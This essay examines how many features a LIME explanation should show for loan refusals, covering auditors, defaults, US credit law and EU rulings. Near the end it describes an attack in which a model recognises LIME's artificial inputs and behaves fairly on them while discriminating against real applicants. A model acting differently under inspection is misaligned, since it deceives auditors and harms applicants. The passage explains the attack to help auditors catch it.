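A loan officer may have only a few minutes for each application. Four features are enough to show which documents to check first, such as the record of missed payments. Two of the other four have effects too small to change this decision on their own. The officer would still need the longer list to notice and question the postcode effect.

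Four features are almost useless to the auditor. If the auditor knows that the software ranked features by the size of their effects, they can work out that the omitted postcode feature changed the score by at most 10 points, the smallest effect shown. It could have lowered the score by 9 points or had no effect. Even K = 8 gives the postcode effect for only one applicant. To find out whether the model lowers scores across a whole neighbourhood, the auditor needs that effect for many applicants, including those the lender approved.

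### Developers and their defaults

Developers set K for everyone who doesn't change the default. They usually know the method better than their users, and they have no stake in any particular loan refusal. If all lenders kept the same default, an auditor could compare their explanations more easily.

In this example, the Python package's default would protect the applicant, because it allows ten features for tables and so would show all eight. A lender that shows four must have changed the setting, and an auditor can ask why.

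But the default of ten features protects the applicant only because the table has few columns. If the model used forty, the same default would leave out the feature ranked eleventh, even though nobody had decided to omit it. Developers choose one number for loans, tumours and film reviews without knowing who will read the explanation or how a missing feature could harm that person.

Users also have little reason to question a default that seems to work. The R package makes them choose K themselves, but a user in a hurry can still copy the number from someone else's code without thinking about it.

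### Readers and the slider

A slider, or a button that reveals more features, would let readers choose how many to see. This would take very little extra computation, because the software can fit all eight features once and then change only the display. The software should keep the weights from that full fit as the reader moves the slider, so that numbers already on the screen don't change.

It's less clear that people would choose the length that helps them most. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) found that people don't always perform best with the explanations they prefer, although it compared kinds of explanation, not lengths. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, the software suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a map of important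 features or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants had learned beforehand to recognise faulty explanations. For example, a mention of the weather meant the suggestion was wrong.

In the first experiment, 30 people ranked kinds of explanation by preference, placing sentences highest and decision trees lowest. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with feature maps, but they were least likely to make several mistakes in a row with decision trees. People who preferred a particular kind of explanation didn't perform noticeably better with it.

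The second experiment, with 60 people, tested what happens when software follows people's preferences. One version chose explanations using only the participant's feedback. Another balanced that feedback against the participant's past mistakes, giving more weight to performance when the software predicted a mistake. With the feedback-only version, people accepted more wrong suggestions (p = 0.02) and took more unnecessary steps (p = 0.04). They rated it better during the drive, but seemed to judge it less favourably afterwards.

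These results are fairly weak evidence against letting readers choose. The 60 participants, most of them university students, were split among four comparisons, or about 15 each if the groups were equal. The evidence on length also supports this conclusion but doesn't settle it. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, more people preferred 16 concepts than preferred 8, although the longer explanations took more time and didn't improve predictions.

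Another problem with a slider is that readers may not know there is anything worth looking for. An applicant who sees three convincing financial reasons has little cause to open the rest of the list. The software could summarize what it has hidden, but "Four more features: −6 points" would sound minor, because the +8 for savings cancels most of the −14 from the other three. Showing the two totals separately would give the applicant a better reason to look.

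### The people responsible for the task

Whoever is responsible for the task could also choose K. The head of an audit team knows that the team is looking for postcode, and the manager of a lending department knows how long an officer can spend on each application. This fits Nofshin and colleagues' experiment with aliens, where people looking for a forbidden feature needed the full list of weights. The lender can also give each group a different view of the same fit, so the auditor's longer list doesn't have to slow down the loan officer.

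Choosing the right number of features won't help if the explanation contains the wrong kind of information. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, argue that people who validate a model and people who act on its advice need different explanations. Their example is a recommended change in medication, explained by weights of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. These weights could help someone check the model, but a nurse or doctor needs to know why the change makes medical sense for this patient, and adding or removing a feature wouldn't tell them.

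Meske and colleagues based their argument on a review of theory, fieldwork with six nursing staff and interviews with six AI experts. That's too little evidence to establish what clinicians in general need, but the distinction is sensible. Whoever is responsible for a task should probably have a say in both the content and the length of the explanation.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that the applicant also needs to understand the refusal and perhaps challenge it, but nobody at the lender is responsible for helping them do so. The lending department might in good faith choose four features because four work well for its officers, and then send the same four to the applicant.

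### Four reasons in US credit law

Regulators can represent applicants who have no influence over the lender and hold all lenders to the same rule. US regulators have come close to suggesting a feature budget. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, including the principal ones, or tell the applicant how to get them. Congress wanted these notices to be useful to applicants. The legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* describes their "pervasive and valuable educational benefit".

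According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation (*Comment for 1002.9*), lenders don't have to give any particular number of reasons, but more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The commentary cites no evidence for choosing four.

It also limits what a lender can leave out. A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every principal reason, even one whose connection to creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant, such as the CFPB's example of "age of automobile". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice could list "postcode" without saying how many points the applicant lost for it.

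A LIME explanation with K = 4 doesn't necessarily give four reasons for refusal, because LIME ranks features by the size of their effects, whether they help or hurt the applicant. In the loan example, one of the four features is income, which helped the applicant. If we remove income and the other feature that helped, postcode moves from sixth place to fourth.

Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed, and listing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. If other applicants vary in the same way as the perturbation samples, the average applicant loses half as many points as this one on each harmful feature. This applicant's shortfalls against that average are then 9 points for debt, 7.5 for missed payments, 5 for credit history and 3.5 for postcode.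 A notice with four reasons would therefore include postcode, which is not among LIME's top four features.

A lender could still stop at three reasons and argue that postcode wasn't a principal one. The commentary doesn't say how large an effect has to be to count as principal.

In *Adverse Action Notices*, a post for lenders, Bankers Compliance says it still occasionally meets institutions that mistake the advice about four reasons for a maximum. This confusion may come partly from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law that requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors that lowered a credit score they used, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. Listing those factors doesn't satisfy Regulation B.

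### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Lenders must still give principal reasons, but some of the guidance and law around that requirement has changed. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm didn't excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added in a note that explanation methods such as surrogates only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is. The agency withdrew the document on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

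The withdrawal didn't repeal the regulation, and the official commentary still requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender that relies on a badly fitting surrogate therefore risks giving the wrong reasons, but it no longer has the CFPB's explicit warning about this.

In April 2026, the CFPB also changed the parts of Regulation B that deal with discrimination, with effect from 21 July 2026. The main change removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The CFPB's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, mentions no change to refusal notices. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports a court challenge, with written arguments due to continue until January 2027.

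This matters for the postcode in the loan example, because people of different races often live in different areas and a postcode can therefore stand in for race. An auditor who finds a large postcode effect can no longer rely on the effects test in Regulation B and may need evidence of intent. Mortgages are different, because the Supreme Court has interpreted the Fair Housing Act to allow claims based on effects, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) notes.

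Lenders may also test less for bias themselves. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the new rule ends banks' legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias. If they stop testing, leaving postcode out of explanations would remove one of the remaining ways to notice that bias.

### Concise explanations in European law

European law gives no number of features to show. The most relevant ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient.

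If the eight weights really were equal, a short LIME explanation would have served her badly too. Any list of four would leave out half of the linear fit, and only sampling noise would determine which four she saw.

A court-appointed expert proposed much fuller disclosure. The company would have to reveal the data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex, as well as the mathematical formula and the value she received for each factor. It would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so she could check the company's answer.

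The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that a person can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must take a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The company doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If the company believes that the information includes a trade secret, an authority or court has to weigh the competing interests.

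Although the word "concise" could support a low K, the explanation must also allow the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An applicant can't easily challenge the use of their postcode if they don't know about it. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) summarises the judgment as requiring enough information for people to understand which of their personal data the company used.

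A lender could probably meet both aims by naming all eight features and giving weights only for the most important. But the judgment doesn't require this format, and a list of names alone wouldn't show that postcode had been enough to change the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation, for certain significant decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Like "principal reasons", the phrase "main elements" doesn't specify how many to give.

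It isn't clear whether this right applies yet. The EU AI Act's *Article 113* (2024) originally set a general start date of 2 August 2026, with no exception for Article 86. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that affect access to essential services.

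Article 86 is outside the chapter with the main duties for high-risk systems but depends on that chapter's definition of high risk. If the delay covers only those duties, the right has applied since August 2026. If it also covers the rules on which systems count as high-risk, applicants have to wait until December 2027. Until a court or authority settles the question, the data protection law applied in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment gives them a firmer basis for a request.

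Fixing K by law would avoid some of this vagueness, but an explanation with K features can describe one refusal well and another badly. Regulators are better placed to decide what an explanation must include than how many features it should show.

### When a short list suits the lender

The lender can see all eight effects before it decides how many to show. If postcode usually ranks between fifth and seventh, setting K = 4 will hide it from most applicants. Every number shown would still be accurate, and the lender could defend the limit as easy to read and cite the CFPB's advice about four reasons.

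Grouping columns would also hide the postcode effect. If the lender combined savings and postcode into "household circumstances", even an explanation that included every feature would show only a harmless-looking +1 for the two together.

One remedy is to make the lender declare K in advance, together with the units and the selection method. The lender could then no longer shorten an explanation because a particular case looked awkward, but it could still study past applications and declare a value of K that usually hides postcode. To prevent this, an outside body would have to approve the choice, or the lender would have to publish how often each feature had a substantial effect without appearing in the explanation. If postcode lowered the score by at least 5 points in a third of refusals but appeared in almost none of the explanations, the omission would be obvious from the published figures.

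A second remedy is to report certain sensitive features regardless of their rank. In the loan example, an applicant would see the top four features and a fifth line with postcode at −7. Under the example's assumptions, the margin of error with 5,000 samples would be about 0.3 points, so the applicant could easily distinguish the effect from zero. The line would be just as useful if the effect were zero, because a feature's absence from a short list doesn't show that it has no effect.

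Someone would have to decide which features belong on the sensitive list, and a lender could get around it. If the lender replaced postcode with distance to the nearest branch, the explanation would correctly show no postcode effect, while the model still gave lower scores to applicants from many of the same streets. Correlated features can also make an explanation misleading when nobody is trying to hide anything. Sarpong and Commey describe a credit model in which income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and warn that a common version of Shapley values understates their joint effect. An auditor therefore needs to examine related features together, not just the one named in the rule.

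The lender could also show the R² and the share of the fit that the explanation leaves out. With K = 4, the applicant would see an R² of 0.77 and learn that 15% of the linear fit was missing. This is a useful warning, but it would look the same if the missing features were innocuous. The 15% figure also understates how much is missing, since the four hidden features make up 29% of the total size of the effects.

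The figure can be even more misleading when few people share the applicant's postcode. Suppose 2% of the samples have the same postcode as the applicant, while a quarter match the applicant on each of the other features. Postcode then accounts for only 0.6% of the linear fit, even though it lowers this applicant's score by 7 points and leads to the loan being refused. A lender could omit postcode and truthfully report that the explanation fits almost as well without it.

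Comparing the hidden effects with the number of points a refused applicant was short would be more informative. A rule could require the lender to show any feature that would have changed the decision on its own, which here means debt, missed payments, credit history and postcode. The lender couldn't avoid the rule by lowering K, because the rule doesn't depend on K. If an applicant missed the threshold by so much that no single feature would have changed the decision, the rule would need a fallback. The lender could then list the largest effects against them.

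Auditors need more technical information too. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask for at least one measure of faithfulness, one of stability, and a statement of the method's known weaknesses. They propose the checklist for researchers and reviewers, so lenders don't have to follow it.

Even with full disclosure, a lender could still deceive an auditor who relied on LIME. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack, demonstrated by Slack and colleagues, in which a model discriminates against real people but behaves fairly on LIME's altered inputs, which it can recognise because they are unrealistic. The explanation then looks fair at every value of K. To catch this, an auditor needs access to the model itself, to test it on realistic applications that differ only in postcode.
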